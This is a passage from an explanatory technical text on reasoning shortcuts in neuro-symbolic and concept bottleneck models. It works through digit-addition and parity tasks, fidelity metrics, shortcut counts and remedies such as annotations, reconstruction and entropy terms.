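Task fidelity corresponds to F1(Y) and concept fidelity to F1(C). Intervenability is close to F1(β), but to measure it, the evaluator starts from real inputs and usually replaces the concepts a few at a time. Espinosa Zarlenga regards intervenability as a practical test of whether a model bases its labels on the concepts or only outputs the concepts alongside the labels.

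Consider the car that recognises pedestrians and red lights perfectly but has learned to stop only for red lights. An evaluator takes an image with a pedestrian and no red light, and replaces both predicted concepts with their true values. The predictions were already correct, so the model still outputs "go". The inference layer is now certain to have received the right concepts, so the mistake must be in that layer.

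An intervention can also select table cells that the extractor's output never selects for any image. Given two 2s, the merging extractor outputs (0, 0), and the label "even" is correct. If an evaluator corrects both concepts to 2 and the table has "odd" in cell (2, 2), the label becomes wrong.

Evaluators often plot accuracy against the number of replaced concepts and look for a rising curve. But accuracy can rise only if some of the predicted concepts were wrong, so a model with perfect concepts has a flat curve whether its inference layer is right or wrong. The end of the curve, where every concept has its true value, is more informative than the slope. Even there, the test covers only the concept combinations that occur in the test images, while an evaluator can compute F1(β) for any combination.

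In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, some models did not become more accurate as true concepts replaced predicted ones. These models allowed leakage, so their inference layers could also use information beyond the named concepts, but other leaky models did improve. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that no property of the concepts alone can guarantee intervenability, which also depends on how the inference layer has learned to use them.

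Low accuracy at the end of the curve can also come from an incomplete concept list rather than faulty reasoning. If the list omits something the label depends on, even the best possible inference layer will make mistakes when its only inputs are the true values of the listed concepts.

### Which combinations to test, and what counts as chance

The one-error model has an F1(β) of 1.00 on the eight pairs it was trained on. When the concepts are right and the training labels fit perfectly, a reasoning error can occur only in combinations left out of training, so a test that uses only the training combinations will miss it. The average over all nine pairs is 0.88, which makes the error look small even though the model is always wrong on the pair left out of training.

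When Bortolotti and colleagues leave some digit pairs out of training, they report separate scores for the familiar and unfamiliar pairs. One of their models, trained with full concept annotations, had an F1(β) of 0.88 on the familiar pairs and 0.31 on the unfamiliar ones.

Digits form only a hundred pairs, so all of them can be tested. In another of their tasks, scenes of two to four objects allow about 86 million combinations, of which they test 100 at random. For driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts, they test 2,000 of about 2.1 million combinations. Random sampling gives a fair estimate of the average, but it can easily miss a rare error. If the inference layer were wrong for one combination in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 would miss every such case about four times out of five.

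The scores also need to be compared with chance. In a task with two equally common labels, random guessing has a precision and recall of 0.5 for each label, so chance level is an F1 of 0.5. A layer that always gives the same label scores 0.67 for that label and 0 for the other, an average of 0.33. A score near 0 means that the layer reliably gives the opposite of the right label, so it has learned something systematic. Chance level is lower with more labels. The sum of two digits has 19 possible values, so random guessing scores about 0.05, and an F1(β) of 0.5 would be well above chance.

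### When the matching is arbitrary

F1(β) depends on the dictionary, and under collapse no dictionary is right. For the merging extractor, symbol 0 has a correlation of 0.5 with each of digits 0 and 2, and symbol 2 never appears. The algorithm has to match symbol 0 arbitrarily with one of the two digits and match the other digit with the unused symbol.

The inference test then feeds that unused symbol to the layer and reads cells that training did not affect. With this extractor, 32 tables label every image correctly, and their F1(β) ranges from 0.44 to 1.00.

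The problem is much worse with ten digits. Suppose an extractor outputs one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones, and its table combines these two symbols correctly. The matching assigns the two symbols to one even and one odd digit, and gives the other eight digits unused symbols. Only 2 × 2 = 4 of the hundred digit pairs lead to cells that the model uses. If the other 96 cells contain random labels, about half will be right by chance, so the expected share of correct labels is (4 + 48)/100 = 0.52.

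Bortolotti and colleagues measured an F1(β) of 0.52 and 0.50 for the two learned-rule models with a collapse score of 0.80 on this task. They take such scores, which are near chance, as a sign of a poor inference layer, but a model that reasons perfectly about parity should score about the same. They also show a collapsed model's learned table, which has only four cells filled in. It gives "even" for two equal symbols and "odd" for two different ones, which is the right rule for parities.

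A low F1(β) still matters to anyone who corrects such a model by hand, because a correction can lead to an unused cell. But a low score does not show that the model reasons wrongly with the concepts it has.

Matching can also fail without collapse. The extractor that outputs the first digit and the sum of both digits modulo 3 merges nothing, but its second concept does not correlate with any value of the second digit, so every dictionary for that concept is equally good. If the evaluator leaves the symbols unchanged, a table that labels every image correctly gets only five of the nine pairs right in the inference test. Marconato and colleagues warn that matching after training works only if the extractor has already learned the true concepts up to reordering and renaming, which they think is unlikely by chance. An evaluator should therefore check F1(C) first and treat a low F1(β) as evidence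 of wrong reasoning only if F1(C) is high.

If the concept score is low because of collapse, the evaluator can repeat the test with coarser concepts. In the three-digit task, the annotations 0, 1 and 2 are replaced with "even" and "odd". The merging extractor then has an F1(C) of 1.00, and the dictionary is unique. F1(β) is also 1.00 for all 32 tables, since they differ only in cells that the new test does not use. The model therefore reasons correctly about parity, but its reasoning about digits remains untested because its extractor does not distinguish 0 from 2.

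## Adding two digits: a task whose labels fix the meaning

Adding two handwritten digits is one task that has no joint reasoning shortcuts. In MNIST-Add, each input is a pair of images of digits from 0 to 9, taken from the MNIST collection, and the label is the sum of the two digits. There are 100 possible pairs and 19 possible labels, from 0 to 18. Bortolotti and colleagues train on 42,000 examples, validate on 12,000 and test on 6,000, and each set covers all 100 pairs. A single extractor reads the two images one at a time, so its reading of one digit cannot depend on the other. The models are trained only on the sums, without digit labels.

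The task is a sanity check, because in theory any model that fits these labels perfectly has the intended semantics. If a model doesn't have the intended semantics, either its training stopped short of a perfect fit or it doesn't meet the theory's assumptions.

### Why no shortcut exists

Assume first that the extractor always outputs a definite symbol, and call its symbol for the digit g a(g). The labels are all correct if

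β(a(g), a(h)) = g + h for all 100 pairs (g, h).

Suppose two different digits g and g′ had the same symbol. The pairs (g, g) and (g′, g) would then lead to the same cell of the table β and get the same label, but their sums, 2g and g′ + g, are different. If 3 and 8 shared a symbol, for example, a single cell would have to contain both 3 + 3 = 6 and 8 + 3 = 11. So no two digits share a symbol, and since there are ten of each, a matches digits to symbols one-to-one. This establishes concept correctness, with the same renaming a in both positions.

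The table then has no freedom left. Each of its 100 cells belongs to exactly one pair of digits, so

β(c₁, c₂) = a⁻¹(c₁) + a⁻¹(c₂),

which is reasoning fidelity. The labels still allow 10! = 3,628,800 ways of naming the digits, but every one of them has the intended semantics. If the developer fixes the rule as ordinary addition, only one naming remains, because a(g) + a(g) = 2g forces a(g) to equal g.

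With a learned table, the labels even supply the dictionary. Bortolotti and colleagues show the table that one of their models learned, before any alignment with annotations. At first sight it looks scrambled, since it gives the sum of "0" and "0" as 8. But the cells where a symbol meets itself contain twice the digit it stands for:

| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
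| **Label for the symbol paired with itself** | 8 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| **Digit it stands for** | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The other cells are consistent with this reading. For "0" and "1" the table contains 7, which is 4 + 3. Anyone who knows the task is addition can therefore decode the model without any annotated images.

### Full coverage and separate reading

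The two steps of the proof need different amounts of data. The ten pairs (g, 0) are enough to show that a is one-to-one, because they have ten different sums, but training must include every pair to fix the table. If the pair (3, 5) is missing, its cell can contain any of the 18 wrong sums without affecting the fit, as in the one-error model for parity. Including (5, 3) doesn't help, because a freely learned table need not be symmetric.

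With still fewer pairs, the first step can fail too, even under a fixed rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives an example with two training sums, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. An extractor that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 gets both sums right, because it computes 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Adding the example 0 + 0 = 0 would reveal the error, because the extractor would compute 1 + 1 = 2.

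The proof also fails if the extractor sees both images at once. It could then do the addition itself and output the tens and units of the sum. For a 7 and a 5 it would output (1, 2), which the table would translate into 12. Every label would be correct, but the concepts would not be the digits in the images, and the model would use only 19 of the table's 100 cells. The argument about shared symbols no longer applies, because the extractor can read the same digit differently depending on its neighbour. Even with a fixed addition rule, it can report a 7 and a 5 as 9 and 3 and still get the right sum. By the counting formula in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, 432 maps from digit pairs to digit pairs produce the right sums even when the only digits are 0, 1 and 2.

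Sharing one extractor between the two positions is less important. If two extractors each see only their own image, each must still be one-to-one, because (g, h) and (g′, h) have the same second symbol but different sums.

### When the extractor outputs probabilities

A trained extractor outputs probabilities, and the proof so far doesn't rule out a model that splits its probability between several symbols and still labels everything correctly. Theorem 3.9, the main theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, covers this case. It again assumes that every image has one correct combination of concepts and that the concepts determine the label. If a task also has no joint shortcuts with definite values, then every model that reaches the maximum likelihood and satisfies a condition called *extremality* has the intended semantics.

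Extremality concerns the inference layer ω. Take two combinations c and c′ for which the layer favours different labels, and let the extractor put probability λ on c and 1 − λ on c′. The layer satisfies the condition if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

max ω(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(max ω(c), max ω(c′)),

where "max ω" stands for the probability of the layer's most probable label. In other words, a layer must not be as sure of its label when the extractor wavers as it can be when the extractor is definite.

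Suppose the extractor gives probability 0.6 to the digits (3, 4) and 0.4 to (3, 5). DeepProbLog then gives 0.6 to the sum 7 and 0.4 to the sum 8. The condition holds because the highest of these probabilities is 0.6, whereas putting all the probability on either pair of digits would give its sum a probability of 1. If 7 is correct, the log-likelihood is log 0.6 = −0.51 instead of 0, so training can still improve the model by making the extractor more definite.

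If we replace this layer with one that picks the most probable combination, the new layer outputs 7 with probability 1, which violates extremality. The extractor could then stay at 0.6 for every image without any loss. The model would predict every label correctly, but α would put only 0.6 on the true digits, so the model would fail concept correctness.

The proof has two steps:

1. At maximum likelihood, every correct label has a probability of 1. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the table β must contain definite labels.
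2. An indefinite α is a mixture of definite maps. Let one of them fit the labels with the given table. Since the task has no shortcuts, the proof takes it that any other map gives a wrong label for some true combination g. If the extractor uses the second map for some images of g, those images get the wrong label. If it divides its probability between the two maps for a single image, the layer receives two combinations with different labels, and extremality keeps the highest probability below 1. Either way, the fit is not perfect.

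The second step doesn't account for maps that fit the same table without being shortcuts. In the two-bit XOR task, flipping both bits leaves the table unchanged, so the original and flipped readings both fit. The proof would need an extra argument there. Addition doesn't have this problem because each way of naming the digits requires a different table.

Addition with a probabilistic-logic layer also has a direct proof. A label has probability 1 only if every combination of symbols with nonzero probability leads to that label. If a symbol had nonzero probability for images of both a 3 and an 8, pairing each image with the same second image would require one cell to contain two different sums. Each symbol can therefore occur with only one digit. Since each of the ten digits needs at least one of the ten symbols, each gets exactly one, and the extractor must assign that symbol probability 1.

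The theorem's premise can hold only if something other than the labels restricts the extractor. If the extractor can combine the concepts freely, every task with two or more concepts has joint shortcuts, because a learned table can undo any one-to-one scrambling of the combinations. On MNIST-Add, it is enough to make the extractor read each image separately.

### Which layers satisfy the condition

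For probabilistic logic, the condition holds because the layer averages the outputs for the individual combinations, weighted by their probabilities. When two distributions peak at different outputs, their average has a lower peak than the higher of the two. This applies to DeepProbLog and to models that learn the table but apply it the same way.

Deep Symbolic Learning, a neuro-symbolic system that learns its rules, does pick the most probable symbols. Bortolotti and colleagues treat this choice as part of the extractor. The inference layer then receives only definite values, so the same argument applies. The guarantee covers the chosen symbols but not the probabilities used to choose them.

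The theorem does not strictly apply to concept bottleneck models. Their inference layer converts label scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly 1, so such a model can approach the maximum likelihood but never reach it. Bortolotti and colleagues prove extremality for layers in which, for each combination, one label's score exceeds all others by at least log M and the remaining scores lie within log M of each other. With 19 labels, the highest-scoring label then has a probability of at least 1/(1 + 18/M), or 0.98 for M = 1,000.

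They also tested a bottleneck model trained on MNIST-Add for 150 epochs (passes through the training data). Of all pairs of combinations with different labels, 95% satisfied extremality. In the other 5%, the mixture exceeded the limit by at most 0.0014.

### Six models on the task

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models on MNIST-Add, using only the sums as labels:

- **DeepProbLog** has the addition rule built in and learns only the extractor.
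- **The unsupervised bottleneck model** has the structure described by Koh and colleagues but receives no concept annotations. An ordinary linear layer, which scores each digit on its own, cannot represent the sum well enough, so this model has a weight for every combination of two digits and a label. Its training objective includes a small entropy term that helps it fit the data.
- **SENN**, the self-explaining neural network, uses one network to predict the concepts and another to compute how much each concept counts for the given image. A third network tries to reconstruct the image from the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues left out two of the method's usual training terms, one because it was too expensive to compute and the other because it conflicts with concept quality.
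- **Deep Symbolic Learning** learns the extractor and a table of labels together, and applies the table with fuzzy logic.
- **DPL\*** also learns its table, but applies it with probabilistic logic.
- **bears\*** trains several extractors in turn. The first learns together with the table, which then stays frozen while the others learn to work with it. Disagreement among them is meant to warn users of unreliable concepts.

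The table shows the metrics from the previous section, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows the spread across runs for each model's most variable score.

| Model | Labels, F1(Y) | Concepts, F1(C) | Inference layer, F1(β) | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | fixed | ±0.01 |
| Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | ±0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | ±0.02 |
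| DPL\* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | ±0.09 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | ±0.08 |
| bears\* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | ±0.15 |

The collapse score is 0.01 for all six, so none of them merges digits to any extent.

The first three models behave as the theory predicts. Two of them received neither the names of the digits nor the rule of addition, and learned both almost perfectly. DPL\* comes close on average, but its runs vary widely. It also predicts the labels imperfectly, so the theorem does not cover the runs that went badly. The same is true of bears\*. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its lower scores to its design, which gives up some performance for better-calibrated uncertainty. In this experiment, however, they set to zero the term that makes its extractors differ from one another, so the design may not fully explain the scores.

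SENN is a different case, since its labels are nearly perfect but its concept score is only 0.80. Bortolotti and colleagues summarise the results as concept scores of at least 0.90 and inference scores of at least 0.75, with bears\* as the only exception. SENN's concept score doesn't fit this summary, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because SENN falls outside the theorem's assumptions. Its second network takes the image as input and can adjust the concept weights to it, so the sum can be right even when a digit is misread. For the same reason, SENN has no single table of labels, and its inference score of 0.75 does not describe one fixed rule.

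### Correct sums from wrong digits

In their appendix, Bortolotti and colleagues also report training the bottleneck model without its entropy term, with nothing else changed. The label score stayed at 0.98, but the concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and the inference score from 1.00 to 0.37.

This looks like a joint shortcut, although the task has none. If the extractor's outputs were definite, giving two digits the same symbol would make at least 18 of the 100 pairs come out wrong, which would limit accuracy to 82% if all pairs were equally common. This model's accuracy is 98%, so its inference layer must be using the exact probabilities, which are lost when only the most probable symbol counts.

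For example, suppose the second image shows a 3, so a 3, 4 or 5 in the first image gives a sum of 6, 7 or 8. The extractor uses only two symbols for the first image. It assigns "s" to a 3, "t" to a 5, and an equal mix of the two to a 4. The table shows possible scores for the three sums, assuming the other sums have negligible scores.

| First image | Output | Score for 6 | Score for 7 | Score for 8 | Label |
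|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | s | 10 | 0 | −30 | 6 |
| 4 | half s, half t | −10 | 0 | −10 | 7 |
| 5 | t | −30 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

All three labels are correct with a probability of over 0.9999. But the 4 has no symbol of its own, and whichever symbol an evaluator assigns to it, the inference layer will give a wrong answer. The concept and inference scores fall, while the label score does not.

This layer even satisfies extremality. The mixture gives its label a probability of 0.99991, slightly below the 0.99995 for either symbol alone. This small difference would be decisive at the exact maximum of the likelihood, but a softmax layer never reaches that maximum, and close to it the difference hardly matters. The stricter condition with log M excludes the example, because each favoured label leads by only 10 while the other two differ by 30.

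The loss on the test set is consistent with this account, since it was 0.26 without the entropy term and 0.11 with it. These values correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.90 for the correct sum. So the two models get equally many sums right, but the one with the wrong concepts is further from the optimum. A developer who looks only at label accuracy would miss the difference. (The published losses are not all comparable across architectures. DPL\* has a loss of 0.02, which is too low for a model that gets a tenth of its labels wrong.)

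The theorem describes the models at the optimum but does not establish whether training finds one. Here, whether it did depended on the entropy term. If this is the same term that Bortolotti and colleagues test elsewhere as a remedy for shortcuts, it rewards the extractor for using all ten symbols about equally often, which discourages it from leaving one unused, as it does in the example.

Adding annotations did not reliably help. When the bottleneck model received full supervision for 20% of the digit pairs, its concept score stayed at 0.99, but its inference score dropped from 1.00 to 0.67. Without the entropy term, the supervised model had a label score of 0.94, a concept score of 0.48 and an inference score of 0.02. Correct annotations can only remove wrong solutions from the optimum, so the theory does not predict this decline. The losses were 0.70 and 1.09, so training probably ended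 far from the optimum.

### A guarantee based on sparse changes

Restrictions other than separate reading can also make labels sufficient. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, prove a guarantee for concepts inside language models. Bortolotti and colleagues describe their method as a variant of the bottleneck model that provably avoids joint shortcuts.

In the main example, a language model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers "yes" for high-income occupations and "no" for low-income ones. For occupations in between, it answers "yes" more often for men than for women. Two concepts, occupation and gender, explain these four classes of behaviour. The aim is to recover both concepts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without using concept annotations.

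The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

- **Linear scores.** The probability of each behaviour class is proportional to exp(w · z), where z lists the values of the concepts and w holds the weights for that class.
- **Sparse differences.** For every concept, there are two classes that differ through that concept alone. Replacing its value in an example from one class with the value from an example in the other must sometimes produce the other behaviour, while replacing any other single concept must never do so.

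In the salary example, gender separates men from women in middle-income occupations, and occupation separates the high-income class from the low-income one.

Goyal and colleagues add a narrow layer to the language model and train it with two objectives. The first is to predict the behaviour class from the layer's output. For the second, they guess a change in a single learned concept for each pair of classes, then search for two examples, one from each class, that differ only by that change. They prove that with linear scores alone, the learned concepts match the true ones only up to an affine transformation, which can still mix gender with occupation. With both assumptions, the concepts match up to reordering and scaling, which corresponds to concept correctness for continuous concepts. If the concepts vary enough, reproducing the true class probabilities then also fixes the weights, up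 to a constant that cancels out.

Addition does not satisfy the second assumption. Changing either digit can turn a sum of 3 into a sum of 4, so neither digit is necessary for the change. Because addition is symmetric, the same holds for every pair of sums where changing one digit can turn one sum into the other. The two guarantees therefore cover different tasks, and a task that fails the conditions of one does not necessarily have shortcuts.

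Goyal and colleagues tested their method on real biographies with simulated behaviour that followed the salary example. They measured disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means each learned concept captures at most one true concept. With three language models, the method scored between 0.80 and 0.91, while a version without the sparsity objective scored at most 0.18. Because they built the behaviour to satisfy the sparsity assumption, the experiment shows that the method works when differences are sparse, but not how often that is the case.

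They concede that sparsity is hard to verify in a given dataset or model. In a case study of when Llama-3.1-8B refuses requests, the method found two directions. They interpret these as a request's harmfulness and topic, but had no true concepts to compare the directions with.

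## Parity of a sum: wrong concepts and wrong reasoning behind correct labels

MNIST-SumParity uses the same digit images as MNIST-Add, and its training set also covers all 100 pairs, but the label is only "odd" or "even". This change alone makes shortcuts possible.

For addition, no two digits could share a symbol, because one cell of the table would then have to contain two different sums. With parity labels, this contradiction arises only if one digit is odd and the other is even. If 3 and 8 shared a symbol, one cell would have to contain both "even" (for 3 + 3) and "odd" (for 8 + 3). If 2 and 8 share a symbol, there is no contradiction, because 2 + 3 and 8 + 3 are both odd, and the same holds for any other digit added to them. The labels therefore force the extractor to separate odd digits from even ones, but not digits of the same parity from each other.

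### Counting the solutions by hand

With only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the solutions are few enough to list. As for addition, we assume that one extractor processes each image separately and outputs definite symbols. It can assign symbols to the three digits in 3³ = 27 ways, and we call each assignment a reading.

If the rule is fixed as ordinary parity, a reading fits the labels when 0 and 2 get symbols of the same parity and 1 gets a symbol of the other parity. Six readings do:

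| 0 read as | 1 read as | 2 read as | Merges 0 and 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | no (the identity) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |

The last two turn every even digit into an odd one and every odd digit into an even one. The labels are still correct, because two odd numbers also have an even sum.

Five of the six maps differ from the identity, so the usual count for fixed rules gives five reasoning shortcuts. One only swaps 0 and 2, a harmless renaming under the definition of intended semantics. The other four merge 0 and 2 and do not satisfy the definition.

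If the model also learns its table, there are two kinds of solution:

- **All three digits have different symbols.** There are 3! = 6 such readings. Each one uses all nine cells of the table, so the labels determine every cell. These 6 pairs of a reading and a table have the intended semantics.
- **0 and 2 share a symbol.** There are three choices for the shared symbol and two for the digit 1, which makes 6 readings. They use only four cells, and the other five can contain anything. Each reading therefore goes with 2⁵ = 32 tables, which makes 192 pairs.

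Of the 198 pairs that produce only correct labels, 192 are joint reasoning shortcuts. In 180 of these, both the concepts and the table are wrong. In the other 12, only the concepts are wrong, because the table matches the parity rule under some naming of the symbols. Such a match requires the unused symbol to behave exactly like one of the two used ones, which is true of only 2 of the 32 tables.

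The result depends on the list of concepts. If the only concept values were "odd" and "even", the extractor could either keep the two names or swap them, and the labels would determine the table in both cases. The task would then have no joint shortcuts.

### The general count

Bortolotti and colleagues generalise this count in Theorem 3.6. It covers models whose extractor and table both give definite values. Let the square bracket equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The number of joint shortcuts is

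Σ [β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data] − C,

where the sum runs over all pairs (α, β), and C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. To get C, multiply the number of possible renamings of each concept by the number of possible reorderings. A concept with n values has n! renamings, and only concepts with equally many values can change places. On the three-digit task, these are the 72 models counted earlier. When both positions share one extractor, as in the hand count, the same renaming applies to both and the positions stay in order, so only 3! = 6 remain.

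In Corollary 3.7 the rule is fixed, so the sum runs over α alone and C becomes 1, which counts the identity. This gives the five shortcuts found above.

For larger sets of digits, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the counting tool countrss and used an approximate counter in the hardest cases. Their published counts for the parity task are:

| Number of digits | Fixed rule | Learned rule | Learned rule, non-redundant |
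|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 1.11 × 10⁵ | 127 |
| 5 | 370 | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 1,400 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.45 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 7 | 25,600 | 8.08 × 10¹⁵ | 261,000 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.39 × 10²⁰ | 4.21 × 10⁶ |

These numbers are about twice the hand counts. For three digits, the published number of joint shortcuts is 384 and the hand count is 192. For four digits, the published number is 111,000 and the hand count is 55,296. With a fixed rule, the factor is exactly two before the identity is subtracted (12 against 6 for three digits, and 64 against 32 for four). Bortolotti and colleagues don't explain the doubling, which has little effect on the growth from row to row.

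The last column treats two tables as the same if they agree on every cell that the extractor's outputs can reach. The 32 tables that go with a merging extractor then count as one, which reduces the 192 shortcuts to 6, or 12 in the published version. For eight digits, the full count for learned rules is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the count for a fixed rule, but the non-redundant count is only 16 times as large. Almost all of the difference comes from cells that no image reaches. Those cells matter to a user who corrects concepts by hand, but they don't make it harder for training to find the right concepts.

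### What six models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained the same six models as for addition, again without concept labels. The table shows averages over five runs, and its last column gives the spread of each model's most variable score.

| Model | Labels, F1(Y) | Concepts, F1(C) | Collapse, Cls(C) | Inference layer, F1(β) | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | fixed | ±0.15 |
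| Bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 | ±0.18 |
| SENN | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 | ±0.06 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 | ±0.03 |
| DPL\* | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 | ±0.05 |
| bears\* | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 | ±0.09 |

No model has a concept score above 0.5, although four of the six get almost every label right. On addition, three of these models had concept scores of 0.98 or more with the same images and architectures, so an inability to recognize the images does not explain the low scores here. The inference scores are at or below chance, but they are weak evidence about the reasoning of the models that collapsed, since a model that combines two parity symbols perfectly also scores about 0.5.

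The bottleneck model's label score averaged 0.90, but its runs were uneven. The spread of 0.18 and the average loss of 0.52 ± 1.04 are consistent with four nearly perfect runs and one that stayed near chance. Without the entropy term, which made a large difference on addition, the label score was 0.98, but the concept score was still only 0.08 and the collapse score 0.72.

The ensemble bears\* uses more symbols than most of the others, probably because Bortolotti and colleagues rewarded its extractors for differing from one another. They did not use this reward for addition. Its concept score is still only 0.30.

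### Why collapse suggests a bias towards simple solutions

A model that gives each digit its own symbol fits the parity labels as well as one that merges digits, so the training objective doesn't reward collapse. Collapse is still the most common outcome, which Bortolotti and colleagues take as a strong hint of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest function that fits the data. An extractor that detects only parity sorts images into two groups instead of ten, and its inference layer needs only four cells of the table instead of a hundred.

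Merging readings may be more numerous, but a random choice among the solutions would produce much less collapse than the trained models show. Extending the hand count to ten digits, with a learned table, gives 833,763,690 readings that fit the labels. They use 7.3 symbols on average, which corresponds to a collapse score of 0.27, and only 90 of them use two symbols. Deep Symbolic Learning and DPL\* have a collapse score of 0.80 (±0.01), so they ended up with two symbols in essentially every run. This would still be surprising if each way of filling the unused cells counted as a separate solution, because two-symbol solutions would then make up about 8% of the total.

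Under the fixed parity rule, a randomly chosen reading that fits the labels uses 6.7 of the ten symbols on average, which gives a collapse score of 0.33. DeepProbLog's measured score is 0.36. Its collapse shows that giving a model the true rule doesn't ensure that it learns the right concepts, but because the score is so close to the random one, it isn't evidence of a bias toward simple solutions.

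### Ten symbols and still the wrong concepts

SENN, the self-explaining network, has almost no collapse and the best concept score of the six, but it gets only about half of the digits right after alignment. An extractor can use all ten symbols and still group different digits under the same symbol, for example by sorting images partly by the shape or slant of the strokes.

Its inference layer also constrains the concepts less than an ordinary table does. The model adjusts the concept weights to each image, so it can produce the right parity from a symbol that stands for both odd and even digits. The simple two-symbol solution then has no particular advantage.

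Bortolotti and colleagues are not quite consistent about what causes the low collapse. In the main text, they attribute it to the flexible inference layer rather than to SENN's training to reconstruct the image from the concepts. In the appendix, they suspect that both contribute. Removing only the reconstruction term from SENN could settle the question, but they don't report that experiment.

### Remedies and the condition each one targets

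In their overview of the field, Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rule, the combinations in the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the training objective. A remedy has to change at least one of them. The next table shows how several remedies, if they worked perfectly, would affect the 198 solutions of the three-digit task.

| Remedy | Condition it targets | Solutions left | Shortcuts among them |
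|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 198 | 192 |
| annotate every 0 | concept correctness | 66 | 64 |
| annotate every 0 and every 2 | concept correctness | 1 | 0 |
| teach the inference layer the true rule | reasoning fidelity | 6 | 4 |
| add a second task: are both digits 0? | concept correctness | 6 | 0 |
| reconstruct the image perfectly | concept correctness | 6 | 0 |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. On this task, annotating the two even digits is enough, because it prevents the model from merging them and leaves only one symbol for the 1. Once the concepts are right, the parity labels determine the table as well, provided that all nine pairs occur in training.

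Ruling out wrong concepts takes many more annotations when the extractor sees the whole input at once. In a 2023 workshop paper, Marconato and colleagues worked this out for the parity of three bits under a fixed rule. Each label applies to four of the eight bit combinations, and the extractor can map each combination to any of the four with the same label. This gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps that fit the labels, of which one is correct. Annotating two combinations for each label reduces the number to 4² × 4² = 256, and only annotating all eight reduces it to one. The number of combinations that must be annotated therefore doubles with each added bit.

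**Separate processing of inputs** needs no annotations and greatly reduces the number of shortcuts. If one extractor reads each of the three bits on its own and in the same way, only the correct map remains of the 65,536. For two digits from 0 to 2 and a learned rule, an extractor that sees both images together has 273,580,344 joint shortcuts, while one that reads them separately has 192. Bortolotti and colleagues use separate processing in their digit experiments, so all the failures in the table of results occur despite this remedy.

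**Rule supervision** feeds the true concepts to the inference layer as definite values and trains it to output the right label. Anyone who has concept annotations can do this without further annotation, because the rule supplies the labels. It removes every faulty table, which leaves the same problem as in DeepProbLog, whose rule is correct from the start. On the three-digit task, the four remaining shortcuts all merge 0 and 2.

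**Training on several tasks** with the same concepts works when another task requires the model to distinguish concepts it could merge in the first. If the model must also predict whether both digits are 0, the pairs (0, 0) and (2, 0) need different answers, so 0 and 2 can no longer share a symbol. It is hard to find enough real tasks that use the same concepts in different ways.

**Reconstruction** trains a decoder to rebuild the image from the concepts. A decoder that receives the same symbol for a 0 and a 2 can't reconstruct both correctly, so perfect reconstruction rules out merging digits. If the model also reads each digit separately and training includes all pairs, that should be enough for the intended semantics.

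One way reconstruction can fail to rule out wrong concepts is through style variables, which the extractor has to pass to the decoder because an image also depends on handwriting. If these variables encode which digit to draw, the extractor can map different digits to the same concept and the reconstruction will still be perfect. Bortolotti and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that the model separates concepts from style.

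The other danger is that the extractor scrambles the concepts. In the three-bit task, reconstruction still allows 4! × 4! = 576 one-to-one maps when the extractor sees all bits together. In the workshop paper's small experiment on this task, which used no handwriting, the trained network reconstructed its input and predicted the parity correctly, but its concepts were wrong.

**Entropy maximisation** rewards the extractor for using all its symbols equally often over the whole data set. This discourages collapse, but an extractor can achieve it without recognising any more digits. Suppose 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, and the extractor reads a random half of all even digits as 0 and the other half as 2. Each symbol then covers a third of the images, so the entropy is at its maximum, and every parity label is correct. But the symbols 0 and 2 don't indicate which even digit is in the image.

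**Contrastive learning** makes altered copies of each image by cropping, blurring or changing the colours. It trains the extractor to give similar concept outputs for copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. Since two 4s usually look more alike than a 4 and an 8, this should encourage a separate symbol for each digit. However, it groups images only by appearance, with no information about which differences distinguish one digit from another.

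Entropy, reconstruction and contrastive learning all act on the extractor. They can improve the table only indirectly, by separating the digits so that the labels can determine more of its cells.

### Testing the remedies together

On the bottleneck model, Bortolotti and colleagues tested all of these remedies except training on several tasks. They annotated digits two at a time, starting with 3 and 4, until they had covered all ten. For rule supervision, they increased the share of digit pairs from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. They also added entropy, reconstruction and contrastive learning, one at a time and all three together. They kept only runs with optimal label scores on the validation set because they wanted to compare models that fit the labels.

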